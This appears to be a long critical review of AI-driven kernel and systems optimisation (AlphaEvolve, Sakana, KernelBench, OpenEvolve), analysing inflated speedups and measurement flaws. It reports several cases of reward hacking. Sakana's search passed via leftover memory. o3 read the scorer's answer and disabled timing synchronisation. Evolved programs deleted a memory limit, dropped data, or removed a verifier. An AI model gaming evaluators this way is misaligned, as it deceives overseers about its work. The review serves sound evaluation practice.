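Outsiders can check one later project, on fully homomorphic encryption, much more thoroughly. This kind of encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it requires hundreds to many thousands of times more computation. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a team from Google and Georgia Tech applied AlphaEvolve to three operations from two existing libraries, Jaxite and CROSS. These operations run on the same family of chips as the training kernels and use the same programming tools, though they aren't training kernels themselves.

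| Operation | Library | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, which refreshes encrypted data | Jaxite | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5× |
| Rotation of encrypted numbers | CROSS | 4.87 ms | 3.75 ms | 1.3× |
| Multiplication of encrypted numbers | CROSS | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms | 1.18× |

Three changes account for the gain in Jaxite. AlphaEvolve first made a loop handle eight steps at a time, which let the chip reuse data it had already loaded and cut the time from 10 to 7.8 ms. It then split a large block of data in two so that the compiler could load one part while the chip worked on the other, which cut the time to 6.3 ms.

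The third change saved the most time, cutting the main stage to about 3.5 ms. Some of the numbers in the calculation always lie between 0 and 255, and a 16-bit format called bfloat16 can represent them exactly, but the old code still included a slow conversion step. According to the title of the published code change, the new version uses one bfloat16 number where the old one used four. This improvement is cleverer than the other two because it depends on a fact about the encryption method as well as on the chip.

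The team describes its baselines as the human-engineered state of the art. Several of its members had helped write Jaxite and CROSS, so they knew the code well and had an interest in presenting it as strong. The results suggest that the two libraries weren't equally well tuned. Jaxite's 2.5× gain came partly from handling several loop steps at once, which is a standard technique. CROSS, which the team credits with state-of-the-art throughput, gained much less.

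The explanation for the rotation speedup is incomplete. The team attributes it mainly to better use of the chip's registers in one stage, whose share of the total time fell from 12% to 4%. But even removing that stage entirely would give a speedup of only 1/0.88 ≈ 1.14×, less than the reported 1.3×. The figures imply that this stage accounts for about 0.43 ms of the 1.12 ms saved, so the rest must have come from other stages. There are also small errors elsewhere. For example, the speedup in Jaxite's main stage, from 9.4 to 3.5 ms, is given as 2.85× but is about 2.7×, though this doesn't affect the headline result.

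When AlphaEvolve optimised an isolated operation, the whole bootstrap became no faster, which is consistent with Amdahl's law. The team then let it change a larger part of the program and scored each candidate on the time for the complete bootstrap, which fell from 10 to 5.6 ms.

People guided the search closely. They chose which parts of the code it could change and wrote prompts that listed the chip's specifications and suggested directions, such as loading data during computation to hide the delay. They also had to extend the evaluator to test every value of a lookup table, because an early version missed some, which made evaluator exploitation possible. Later tests encrypted random inputs, ran the new code, decrypted the results and compared them with the right answers. A programmer reviewed the best version before adding it to the library. The team would like software to prove that old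 and new code are equivalent, but regards that as an unsolved research problem.

Jaxite's old code and all three changes are public, and Google Cloud customers can rent the chip, so readers can time both versions themselves. Nobody outside Google can do this with the Gemini kernel.

### Contest placings and customer reports

Google engineers presented preliminary results for XLA in October 2025, in the *Magellan* slides published by LLVM (2025). One task was to decide how to divide a model among several chips, using problems from a contest that Google had held that year. AlphaEvolve's solution would have placed fourth among 20 teams, which is a useful comparison because the teams were trying to solve the same problem. On another task, choosing among equivalent versions of a program, AlphaEvolve's heuristic beat manual ones by 7%, based on a model's estimates of the costs. The engineers note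 that they hadn't yet tested either result in the full compiler.

Customers report far larger gains with much less detail. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues wrote that the payments company Klarna had doubled the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius quote Klarna's engineers, who say that the search tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". Rex Lin, the data scientist in charge, builds models trained on billions of payment events, according to his Google Cloud speaker profile. None of these accounts identifies the hardware, shows the code or describes how well engineers had tuned the original.

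That last omission matters most. By Amdahl's law, doubling a program's speed requires changing parts that take up at least half of its running time, so Klarna's gain can't have come from a minor kernel. A training program can also run at half speed for mundane reasons, such as processors spending much of their time waiting for data. Google got 1% from a kernel that experts had already worked on, and the difference from Klarna's 100% is probably due more to the two starting points than to the search.

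It is also unclear what doubled, because the May account refers to training speed and the July quote to throughput, which usually means examples processed per second. A model can process examples twice as fast and still take just as long to reach a given quality if it needs twice as many. Klarna says quality improved, but not how it was measured. Six thousand programs in three weeks is one every five minutes, so Klarna could have tested most of them only briefly unless it ran many at once.

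The result is more impressive because Klarna had to keep its training reproducible. InfoQ describes the requirement as bit-exact, which presumably means that repeated runs must agree to the last digit. This rules out some common ways of gaining speed, because chips often run faster when they can add numbers in any order. But InfoQ also notes that all the performance figures in Google's July announcement come from Google or its customers, with no independent benchmarks.

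The software company Schrödinger reports a larger speedup, of roughly four times, in both training and running neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Novikov and colleagues again give no baseline. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used AlphaEvolve to write kernels for its Frontier supercomputer. Oscar Hernandez Mendoza, a computer scientist there, calls the work "an encouraging first step" in his statement to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius but gives no speed figure.

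## Kernel speedups tested in public, and how measurements go wrong

In February 2025 the startup Sakana AI announced an evolutionary search that it said wrote kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. Sakana published the kernels, and outside users who ran them soon found that some of the speedups weren't real. Nobody outside Google can test the Gemini kernel this way, so Sakana's case is a much clearer example of how kernel measurements can fail.

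### Sakana's claim and its correction

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns PyTorch code into kernels written in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. Once the system has a working kernel, it shows several language models up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asks for a better one. An evaluator compares each new kernel's output with PyTorch's and times the kernel on an H100 data-centre GPU.

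The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark. *CudaForge* (2025), a paper on a similar system, describes KernelBench's 250 tasks: 100 basic operations such as matrix multiplication (Level 1), 100 combinations of operations (Level 2) and 50 whole neural networks (Level 3). Each task comes with reference code in PyTorch, and the speedup is the reference code's running time divided by the kernel's.

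In their February report, Lange and colleagues claimed that their kernels were at least as fast as default PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52x on those 186 tasks and 1.34x on all 250. Speedups of 50x or more, which were closer to the publicized figures, came from operations such as multiplying by a diagonal matrix.

The February report covers only inference. The team left out the backward pass, the extra computation that training requires, so even without any bug, the report contained no evidence about training speed. But a news report reposted as Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* describes the company's claim as training certain models up to 100 times faster.

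The news report also mentions a user who measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who found that the original code was subtly wrong. Sakana soon admitted that its search had sometimes bypassed the correctness check through "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to a statement quoted in Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). A fuller copy of the statement, in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, adds that the system could exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised a revised paper.

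Outside users traced the memory exploit to leftover results. An evaluator usually runs the reference code too, which leaves the right answer in the chip's memory. If the kernel then allocates memory for its own output, it may get the same block with the answer still in it. The kernel can then pass the test quickly while doing almost no work.

In *EvoEngineer*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) later reran Sakana's released Level 1 kernels on an H100 with KernelBench's public test code. Sakana had not released the system itself, so the team also rebuilt it from its description and ran their version on the same tasks.

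| Level 1 kernels | Median speedup over default PyTorch | Median speedup over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| As Sakana reported | 1.13 | 2.53 |
| Sakana's released kernels, rerun | 0.82 | 1.38 |
| Rebuilt system | 1.10 | 1.19 |

The released kernels beat default PyTorch on 22 tasks, down from 63. Guo and colleagues warn that the first row isn't strictly comparable with the others because Sakana's test script wasn't public. The rebuilt system beat PyTorch on 49 tasks, which suggests the method finds faster kernels, though the typical gain was about 10%.

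### The stricter benchmark

Sakana's revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), appeared in September 2025. It introduces a new benchmark, robust-kbench, and examines what had gone wrong with the old one, KernelBench. The team ran an improved version of their search on KernelBench's first two levels and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they removed the tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49x.

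Their lists contain nearly 90 of the 200 tasks. On some, the correct output hardly depends on the input, or is so close to zero that rounding errors can hide a wrong answer. On most, the PyTorch reference does unnecessary work. The team relied on a language model to identify these inefficient references, so that list probably contains some mistakes, and 1.49 is a rough figure. Even so, flawed tasks clearly accounted for much of the original average.

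The new benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values, and covers some backward passes. On its tasks, the search produced useful speedups, though far below 100 times. Its kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as default PyTorch in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass.

### Why a search finds the flaws

Evaluator exploitation, which Sakana and many others call reward hacking, can happen without any intention to cheat. Suppose legitimate kernels for some task can be at most 1.5 times as fast as the reference, and one candidate in 500 triggers a bug that makes it look 50 times as fast. A search that tries 1,000 candidates has an 86% chance of triggering the bug at least once. When that happens, the false result ranks first. In an evolutionary search it also becomes a parent, so later candidates inherit the exploit.

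Some exploits look more deliberate. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by the AI testing organisation METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel. Its program instead searched the running test code for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also turned off the synchronisation that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish.

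Even with a sound evaluator, picking the kernel with the best timing overstates its speed. If single timings vary by about 3% and a search times 100 equally fast kernels once each, the best one will look about 7.5% faster than it is. Timing the winner again in a fresh set of runs removes this bias.

A search can also fit its tests too closely. For programming contest problems, *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) took the programs that scored best on public tests and scored them again on private ones. Two of the four evolutionary systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a similar design for GPU kernels, with realistic tasks that the agents can't see.

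### What inflates a speedup

Slow reference code is the most common flaw in the September lists. One KernelBench task is to multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. For 4,000×4,000 matrices, the ordinary method takes 64 billion multiplications, nearly all of them by zero. Multiplying each row by its diagonal entry takes 16 million. Sakana's search found this shortcut, and the resulting kernel ran 51 times as fast as the reference. The speedup is real, but a programmer could get most of it by changing one line of PyTorch.

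Another task allowed an even larger speedup because its output is always the same. It ends with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Each list in this task has only one number, so its share is always 1, whatever the earlier steps produce. The winning kernel returned that constant and ran 124 times as fast as the reference. Its code still contains the loops for the earlier steps but never uses their result. The output is correct for this task, but the kernel would be useless in any network where the softmax receives more than one number per list.

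Too few test inputs can hide ordinary bugs. The diagonal-matrix kernel, which Lange and colleagues print in full, works through each row in stretches of 128 numbers. If the last stretch runs past the end of the row, the 32-bit version writes zeros into the start of the next row, which comes directly after it in memory. The kernel can therefore overwrite correct results when the matrix's width isn't a multiple of 128. KernelBench tests each task with only one input size, so it can't detect a bug that depends on size.

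A loose tolerance has a similar effect. A test has to accept small rounding errors, but an error that is small for one task may be huge for another. The average output of a softmax over 10,000 numbers is 0.0001, so if the test accepts errors of up to 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros will usually pass. KernelBench's softmax task is on Sakana's list of flawed tasks because all its outputs are this close to zero.

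Timing can also go wrong because a program hands work to the GPU and continues without waiting. If the timer stops before the GPU finishes, it measures little more than the handover. For very small kernels, the CPU's preparation can take longer than the kernel itself, so a search may end up optimising the preparation instead of the kernel.

Even careful teams can measure different things. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares newer kernels with Sakana's. Sakana averaged the elapsed time of 2,000 runs, whereas the newer study used a profiler that records the kernel's own time on the chip. The two teams also used different versions of PyTorch, and different versions can choose different library kernels for the same operation. The comparison uses each team's speedup over its own baseline, so the baselines may account for part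 of any difference.

That study also checks whether Sakana's kernels are genuine. For each of 59 tasks, it starts with the fastest kernel marked correct, rejects it if it games the test or merely calls PyTorch's existing functions, and moves to the next fastest until one passes. This check is sensible because a program that calls the library can be correct and fast without containing a new kernel.

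Tuning a kernel to a single input shape produces real speedups, but they may not carry over to other shapes. On two of the simpler tasks in robust-kbench, the evolved kernels lost speed when Lange and colleagues tried shapes that the search had not used. The gains held up on a more complex task, a block of an image-recognition network. Google partly avoided this problem with the Gemini kernel by keeping half of the input shapes out of the search.

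A kernel can reuse earlier answers left in memory even when the evaluator's files are protected. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes a sensible rule that agents may change only the kernel, while the test code, data and reference stay fixed. The evaluator should also overwrite the output memory before each run and keep the reference answer in a separate process.

### One kernel, three speedups

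A kernel's speedup depends heavily on the reference code it is compared with, even if every measurement is accurate. The following numbers are invented, but the reasons behind them are typical.

Suppose an operation multiplies every number in a table by a weight, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. The table has 50 million two-byte numbers, or 100 MB. The arithmetic takes very little time, so the running time depends almost entirely on moving data between the chip and its main memory.

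Default framework code runs the three steps separately. Each step reads the whole table and writes it back, so the data crosses the chip's memory connection six times. At 50 microseconds (µs) per crossing, this takes 300 µs. A new kernel reads the table once, does all three steps on the chip, and writes the result once, so it needs two crossings and takes 100 µs.

A compiler can combine the steps too. Its version needs the same two crossings but uses the memory connection slightly less efficiently and takes 120 µs. The version in the chip maker's library, which specialists have tuned for years, takes 80 µs.

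There is also a physical limit. If the memory delivers at most 3,000 GB a second, moving 200 MB takes at least 67 µs.

| Version | Time | Speedup of the new kernel over it | Share of the maximum possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default framework code | 300 µs | 3.0 | 22% |
| Compiled code | 120 µs | 1.2 | 56% |
| New kernel | 100 µs | – | 67% |
| Vendor library | 80 µs | 0.8 | 83% |

A claim that the kernel is three times as fast as PyTorch would be true. But switching to it would save only 17% of the time for a user who already compiles their code, and would take 25% longer for a user of the vendor library. Because of the limit, no kernel that reads and writes the whole table can be more than 4.5 times as fast as the default code, so a reported speedup of 10 would have to be an error.

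Compiled PyTorch isn't always harder to beat than default PyTorch, as Sakana's kernels show. In the February report, the median speedup for whole networks was 1.29 over default PyTorch and 0.92 over compiled PyTorch, so the typical kernel was slower than compiled code. For basic operations, compiled PyTorch was easier to beat, with median speedups of 1.13 over default and 2.53 over compiled. Lange and colleagues note that compiling doesn't always help, especially with simple tasks. A speedup reported against only one of the two can therefore make kernels look better or worse than they would against the other.

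Some newer benchmarks instead score kernels against the fastest time the hardware allows. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) cites one called SOL-ExecBench, where SOL stands for "speed of light", the engineers' term for this limit. Nvidia keeps a public leaderboard for it, which *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists along with AgentKernelArena, a benchmark designed to test whether gains generalise. A score against the hardware limit doesn't depend on how well somebody wrote the reference code, though someone still has to calculate the limit correctly.

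### Public results from evolutionary systems

The table lists the main result for each of four public systems. The speedups can't be ranked because each team measured against different code.

| System | Chip | Reference code | Correctness test | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoEngineer, 2025 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | CUDA kernels that a language model had written as starting points | five test cases | median of 2.72 |
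| Sakana's revised system, 2025 | Nvidia H100 | default PyTorch | several input sizes and starting values | up to 2.5 |
| K-Search, 2026 | Nvidia H100 and B200 | FlashInfer, an expert-written library | test suite with inputs from real traffic | average of 0.56 |
| KernelFoundry, 2026 | Intel graphics chips, including the Arc B580 | PyTorch | comparison with the reference output | average of 2.3 |

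EvoEngineer's 2.72x speedup mainly measures how much the search improved on its own first drafts. Guo and colleagues allowed 45 attempts for each of 91 operations from KernelBench. With the settings that produced the 2.72x figure, 30 operations were still slower than PyTorch in the best of three runs. The best kernel from any of their settings was 36.75 times as fast as PyTorch. After Sakana's experience, a speedup that large is a reason to check the reference code closely.

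The paper's abstract also pairs the 2.72 speedup with a validity rate of 69.8%, the share of generated kernels that worked correctly. But the two figures come from different versions of the system running on different language models. The version with the 2.72 speedup had a validity rate of 56.8%, and the version with 69.8% validity had a median speedup of only 1.20.

*KernelFoundry* (Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues, 2026), an Intel paper from a leading machine-learning conference, adapts MAP-Elites, a method that keeps a varied set of programs. The system sorts kernels into 64 cells by how they use memory, how far their algorithm departs from the PyTorch original and how their parallel threads coordinate. It can also write kernels with adjustable block sizes, which it then tunes on the actual chip.

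Its scoring rule has a useful side effect. A kernel that doesn't compile scores 0, one that compiles but gives wrong answers scores 0.1, and a correct one scores

0.5 + 0.5 × min(1, speedup / target),

where the target is normally 2. A speedup of 1.5 therefore scores 0.875, while speedups of 2 and 50 both score 1. The search gains nothing from an absurdly large speedup, which removes some of the reward for exploiting a timing bug. The cap doesn't help if a false result looks only twice as fast, and it also stops rewarding honest gains beyond the target.

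The average speedup of 2.3 is hard to interpret without the individual results, because nine tasks with no gain and one with a speedup of 14 would give the same average. Wiedemann and colleagues acknowledge KernelBench's known flaws and test their system on robust-kbench as well. They wrote most of their kernels in SYCL, an open programming standard that works on chips from several makers. Engineers have put much less work into SYCL kernels than into CUDA ones, so a working SYCL kernel may be valuable even if its speedup is modest.

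*K-Search* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has the strongest reference of the four, FlashInfer, which experienced engineers have optimised heavily. The paper tests its system on four kernels for running large language models. Three are for attention, and one is for mixture of experts, which routes text through specialised parts of a network. A score of 100 means the same speed as FlashInfer, and an incorrect kernel scores zero.

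| Kernel | K-Search | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, GQA decode | 76.0 | 44.2 | 27.7 |
| Attention, MLA prefill | 57.4 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| Attention, MLA decode | 47.1 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 44.1 | 3.1 | 27.9 |

Each system had 120 attempts per kernel, and the scores are averages over three runs. The gain of up to 14.3 times highlighted in the abstract is K-Search's mixture-of-experts score divided by OpenEvolve's. The figure is correct, but K-Search's mixture-of-experts kernels ran at less than half the speed of the human-written one. Cao and colleagues say that the generated kernels rarely beat FlashInfer. They did report a narrow win on a public contest task, at 1,030 µs against the best posted time of 1,074 µs, but they timed their own kernel locally after submissions had closed.

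In the FlashInfer result, a short evolutionary search reached about half the speed of a kernel that specialists had spent years on. This shows why a speedup of two or three over PyTorch is weak evidence of how a search compares with human experts. Default PyTorch has to handle almost any combination of operations, and nobody has tuned it for each one. The result doesn't show a permanent limit, because 120 is few attempts and language models have improved since.

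### What a kernel claim should publish

Sakana's mistake came to light within days because the company had released its kernels. For outsiders to be able to check a claim properly, its makers should publish at least the following:

- the kernel, the reference code and the whole evaluator, with the chip and all software versions
- running times as well as ratios, for default framework code, compiled code and the fastest library version available, along with the hardware limit where someone can calculate it
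- every input shape and number format in the tests, including shapes kept out of the search and awkward sizes that don't divide evenly into blocks
- the permitted error, compared with the typical size of the correct output
- the timing method, the number of repeats and the variation between them, with a fresh timing of the winner
- the result for every task attempted, including failures, and the number of candidates tried
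- an explanation of what makes the kernel faster, which a person has checked against the code, for any unusually large speedup

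## Scheduling and systems results that outsiders can rerun

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, ran OpenEvolve, an open system for evolutionary code search, on 11 tasks from computer systems research, the field that designs schedulers, databases and networks. The tasks are much like Google's Borg scheduling problem, but most of the human baselines come from published papers. For several tasks, the team evaluated candidate programs with the simulator from the original paper. A search costs at most a few tens of dollars, so other groups can afford to repeat it.

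### How the two studies worked

In the October study, different students worked on different tasks over the summer of 2025, mostly with mixtures of OpenAI and Google models. Their searches ran for 70 to 400 rounds, took between 40 minutes and 12 hours, and cost at most $20 per task. These figures exclude the time people spent on prompts and evaluators, which Cheng and colleagues put at a few hours to a few days. The search automates only two stages of a research project, designing algorithms and evaluating them, which together took up about 42% of research time in the team's survey of 31 PhD students.

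The students' settings varied so much that their results are hard to compare. A follow-up in December, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used equal conditions. The team dropped two of the October tasks and added one, which left ten. They paired each of three open search systems (OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA) with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro, and ran each of the six combinations three times per task, for 100 rounds per run.

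### Results task by task

The table compares the human score with the best of the six averages from December. The last column counts the combinations whose average beat the human score.

| Task | Human score | Best average | Combinations ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair faulty traffic counters in a network | 0.822 | 0.954 | 6 |
| Copy data to many cloud regions (lower is better) | 626 | 690 | 0 |
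| Balance load among experts | 0.127 | 0.134 | 1, with 3 level |
| Place language models on GPUs | 21.9 | 26.3 | 6 |
| Reorder tables so a language model can reuse earlier work | 0.692 | 0.729 | 6 |
| Order a batch of database transactions | 2,725 | 4,239 | 6 |
| Finish a job by a deadline on cheap cloud machines (lower is better) | 101.7 | 95.7 | 2 |
| The same with several cloud regions (lower is better) | 92.3 | 79.5 | 6 |
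| Improve a team of language-model agents | 0.380 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Control congestion in a data-centre network | 69.0 | 115.2 | 5, with 1 level |

Every combination of system and model beat the human result on five tasks, a strong showing for searches this cheap, but none did on two others. The column of best averages slightly overstates the method's performance, because a user has to choose a system and a model before seeing the results. On the single-region deadline task, four of the six combinations would have produced a worse policy than the human one.

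The October study also had failures. On one task, compressing the weights of a small language model, the search only adjusted numbers in a handwritten rule. The paper's summary table lists the result as 14.2% less accurate by the usual measure, but its appendix reports accuracy slightly better than before. Another experiment, on cache code for GPUs, produced a program that was still slow and failed some tests.

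The deadline task is an example of a real gain. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, called spot instances, at 60% to 90% off, but can take them back at any time. Each switch to a new machine takes set-up time. The human-designed policy, Uniform Progress, spreads the work evenly. A job that needs 10 hours of computing within 20 hours, for example, should have done half an hour of work after the first hour. When the job falls behind, the policy takes any spot machine available, even one that will disappear within minutes, so it can lose much of its time to switching. The evolved policy records how long spot machines have lasted. It can wait for better conditions when there is time to spare. When time runs short, it rents a regular machine and stays on it until the spot supply looks stable.

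In December the best evolved policy saved 6% more than Uniform Progress on average, and up to 35% more on individual recordings of machine availability. Cheng and colleagues cite the 35% in their introduction and attribute it to the multi-region version, where the policy they describe saved 17% on average. The 6% is a better guide to what users of the single-region policy could expect.

### Balancing the load among experts

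The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are spread across GPUs, and each piece of text passes through only a few experts. If one GPU holds several popular experts, the other GPUs finish early and wait for it. The balance factor is the average load per GPU divided by the highest load. A factor of 1 means that every GPU has the same load, and a factor of 0.66 means that the busiest GPU does about one and a half times the average work.

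The balancing algorithm assigns groups of experts to machines, makes extra copies of the popular experts, and then places all the copies on GPUs. It has to run again when traffic changes, so its speed matters too.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek has published an algorithm that sorts the experts by load and assigns each in turn to the least busy GPU that still has room. Suppose six experts have loads of 10, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 2, and two GPUs have room for three experts each. The first GPU ends up with 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 and the second with 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. The average is 12, so the balance factor is 12/14 ≈ 0.86.

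The evolved algorithm assigns the sorted experts to GPUs in a zigzag order of 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 2. In the example, this gives 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 and 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, for a slightly worse balance of 12/15 = 0.80. But it is faster because an expert's place depends only on its position in the sorted list, so the software can calculate all the places in one batch, whereas DeepSeek's version runs a slow loop in Python.

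The team also had access to unpublished code from a leading AI company, whose engineers had already thought of the zigzag.

| Version | Time in the October study | Time in the December study | Balance factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's open code | 540 ms | 693 ms | 0.66 |
| Unpublished company code | 19.6 ms | 19.5 ms | 0.66 |
| Evolved code | 3.7 ms | 1.51 ms | about the same |

All three versions balanced the simulated load about equally well, probably because the extra copies of popular experts had already evened it out. The evolved code was about 5 times as fast as the company's in October and 13 times as fast in December. It was 146 times as fast as DeepSeek's code in October and 459 times as fast in December, but much of that gain came from removing the Python loop, which the company's engineers had also done.

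Cheng and colleagues argue that the language models had almost certainly never seen the company's code, so the search must have found the zigzag independently. That is plausible, although the general idea is familiar from fantasy sports leagues, where players pick their teams in a zigzag order.

The speedup is reported inconsistently. It is 2-fold in the October summary table but 5-fold in the text. In December, Cheng and colleagues credit the 13-fold speedup to OpenEvolve in the introduction and to ShinkaEvolve in the case study. ShinkaEvolve's average combined scores for balance and speed on this task, 0.118 and 0.120, are below the human score of 0.127, so the 13-fold result seems to come from one good run rather than a typical one.

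The value of the speedup is also doubtful. If a server rebalances once a minute, the company's code takes up only 0.03% of the time, so making it faster saves almost nothing. Better balance would be worth far more. Where the busiest GPU limits throughput, raising the balance factor from 0.66 to 0.73 would let the same hardware process about a tenth more text. But the evaluator gave balance and speed equal weight, and the search improved speed, which was easier to improve. The team admits that it struggled to choose these weights.

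An earlier evaluator for this task had a loophole. The language model achieved excellent balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts, so the team had to require at least one copy of every expert.

### How strong the baselines were

Members of the Berkeley team had helped write several of the papers whose algorithms they were trying to beat, including those on transactions, cloud copying and the deadline problem. They knew these algorithms well and had little reason to make them look weak. The deadline paper had won an award at NSDI, a leading conference on networked systems. Still, an algorithm from one paper is a weaker baseline than code that several groups have competed to improve.

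A good example is placing language models on GPUs, where the starting program, taken from the published work, put each model on the first GPU with enough memory. The evolved version then tries moving or swapping models between GPUs and keeps changes that reduce the load on the most heavily loaded GPU. This kind of local search is a standard technique, and the 20% gain suggests nobody had yet tried it on this problem.

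The transaction result compares algorithms designed for different conditions. The published algorithm, Shortest Makespan First, has to work quickly and without full advance information about what each transaction will read or write. Under those conditions, OpenEvolve only produced the same algorithm, which the language model had probably learned from the paper. OpenEvolve did better when the team allowed the algorithm to use the whole batch in advance and take more time. No published algorithm existed for that version of the problem, so the human score in the table comes from a method designed for a harder one.

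The size of that gain is unclear too. Cheng and colleagues write that the evolved algorithm cuts the time to finish all transactions by 60%. But if their scores measure speed, a rise from 2,725 to 4,239 shortens the time by only about 36%, close to the 34% they reported in October.

For scheduling across several cloud regions, the baseline was the team's own extension of Uniform Progress, which tries the regions in turn. For load balancing, outsiders can repeat the comparison with DeepSeek's code, but not the more demanding comparison with another company's code, which remains private.

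### Simulators and new workloads

Most of the scores come from simulators, some of them very simple. The transaction simulator assumes that every operation takes the same time, which is not true of a real database. The load-balancing simulator has 168 lines of code. The balancing code's running times are real measurements, but the balance factor is computed from simulated traffic.

In the congestion result, the search also seems to have adapted to a peculiarity of the test. In the simulated scenario, ten computers suddenly start sending data to one receiver that is already handling another transfer. The most effective change in the evolved code started each new transfer at a tenth of the link's full speed, so the ten together exactly fill the link. Under the same rule, a hundred senders would send ten times what the link can carry, and a single sender on an idle link would start far too slowly.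 Cheng and colleagues present the change as a counterintuitive discovery that cut the average queue by 49%, but that figure may apply only to scenarios with about ten senders.

The deadline task had better safeguards. The search used only 30% of the recordings of machine availability, and the team reported results on the full set. That set apparently includes the 30%, so results on the other 70% alone would have been cleaner. The team says that policies evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on unseen ones, but the appendix it cites is less clear. Searches that used 3% of the training recordings are compared there with searches that used all of them, and the curves are similar and the ranking of methods is the same. The advice to use varied tests is sensible, but this experiment does little to show how much they help.

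More detailed feedback didn't always help either. On the deadline task, showing the language model only the overall cost saved 7.7%, and adding the five worst cases raised savings to 13.0%. With a full breakdown of every case, savings fell to 10.2%, which the team attributes to overfitting.

Several searches exploited their evaluators. When the team let the language model rewrite whole files, one program for placing models on GPUs deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. A program for copying data between clouds cut costs by 90% by leaving out some of the data. In the agent task, the evaluator penalised failures of verification, so the search raised its score by removing the agent that did the verifying. On a separate set of programming tasks, the resulting agents had a success rate of 30%, compared with 40% for the original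 agents. Limiting the language model to small edits inside marked parts of the code prevents some of these tricks.

*AdaEvolve* (2026), a later paper on a search that adjusts its own settings as it runs, reports results on seven of the same tasks with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On the transaction batch, the search scored 4,348 with GPT-5, slightly above the best December average on what appears to be the same scale. This supports the claim that a search can reliably reach such scores in the simulator. Testing whether the schedules would be as good in a working database requires running them there.

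### What public access to AlphaEvolve changed

Since July 2026, outsiders have been able to run AlphaEvolve itself on problems like these. They have to build the evaluator themselves, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. A Google tutorial begins with two small exercises that don't need a GPU: packing circles into a square and finding a short round trip through a set of cities.

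Access to the search is not enough to rerun Google's production results. To repeat the Borg search, an outsider would also need Google's simulator, workload records and old scheduling rule, which the service does not include. Results from Google's customers are just as hard to repeat without the customers' own code, data and evaluators.

Outsiders can now run AlphaEvolve on public tasks such as the Berkeley ones, with the same evaluator and budget as the open systems. That would improve on comparisons like the one by Assumpção and colleagues, who had to rely on Google's published scores. Cost could still be an obstacle, and InfoQ notes that Google's announcement didn't include prices. A run today may also use different language models from those behind the 2025 results, so a better or worse score wouldn't show whether the original claims were right.

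Results from open systems are easier to reproduce, especially when the system uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep. Assumpção and colleagues ran CodeEvolve with one such model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on two circle-packing problems at about a tenth of the cost of using leading closed models. Another group could repeat that experiment years later with the same model and code.

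Outsiders don't always need to repeat a search if the original team shares a full record of it. *ROAR* (2026) proposes a common platform for such records, because general-purpose tracking tools leave each team to choose its own names and definitions. If teams also deposited their unsuccessful runs, readers could work out how often a search fails, which they can't do from a list of best results.

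## What the evolutionary search adds: controlled comparisons

AlphaEvolve combines an evolutionary loop with strong language models, a lot of computing power and expert advice. A new record shows that the combination worked, but not which part mattered. Finding that out requires changing one part while keeping the rest fixed, or giving a simpler method the same problem and budget. Google ran a few such tests, and outside groups have since run many more.

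### Google's ablations

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve and tested it on two tasks: the search for matrix multiplication schemes and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

| Version | What changes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | every prompt contains the same starting program | both |
| No context | the prompt gives no background on the problem | both |
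| No evolved prompts | the language model no longer drafts part of its own instructions | matrices |
| Loss function only | the search may rewrite only the function that measures the error | matrices |
| Small model only | one small language model proposes every change | matrices |

They plot each version's score against the share of the computing budget used, with three runs from different random seeds. They conclude that every part they removed had contributed significantly.

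The curves give the budget only as a percentage, so the absolute amount is unknown. The score combines all the matrix sizes into one number, which doesn't show whether the version without evolution would still have found a scheme with 48 multiplications. Both tasks are mathematical, so the comparisons don't cover the scheduling rule or the training kernel. Every version also kept the human-written evaluator and problem statement, so their contribution wasn't measured.

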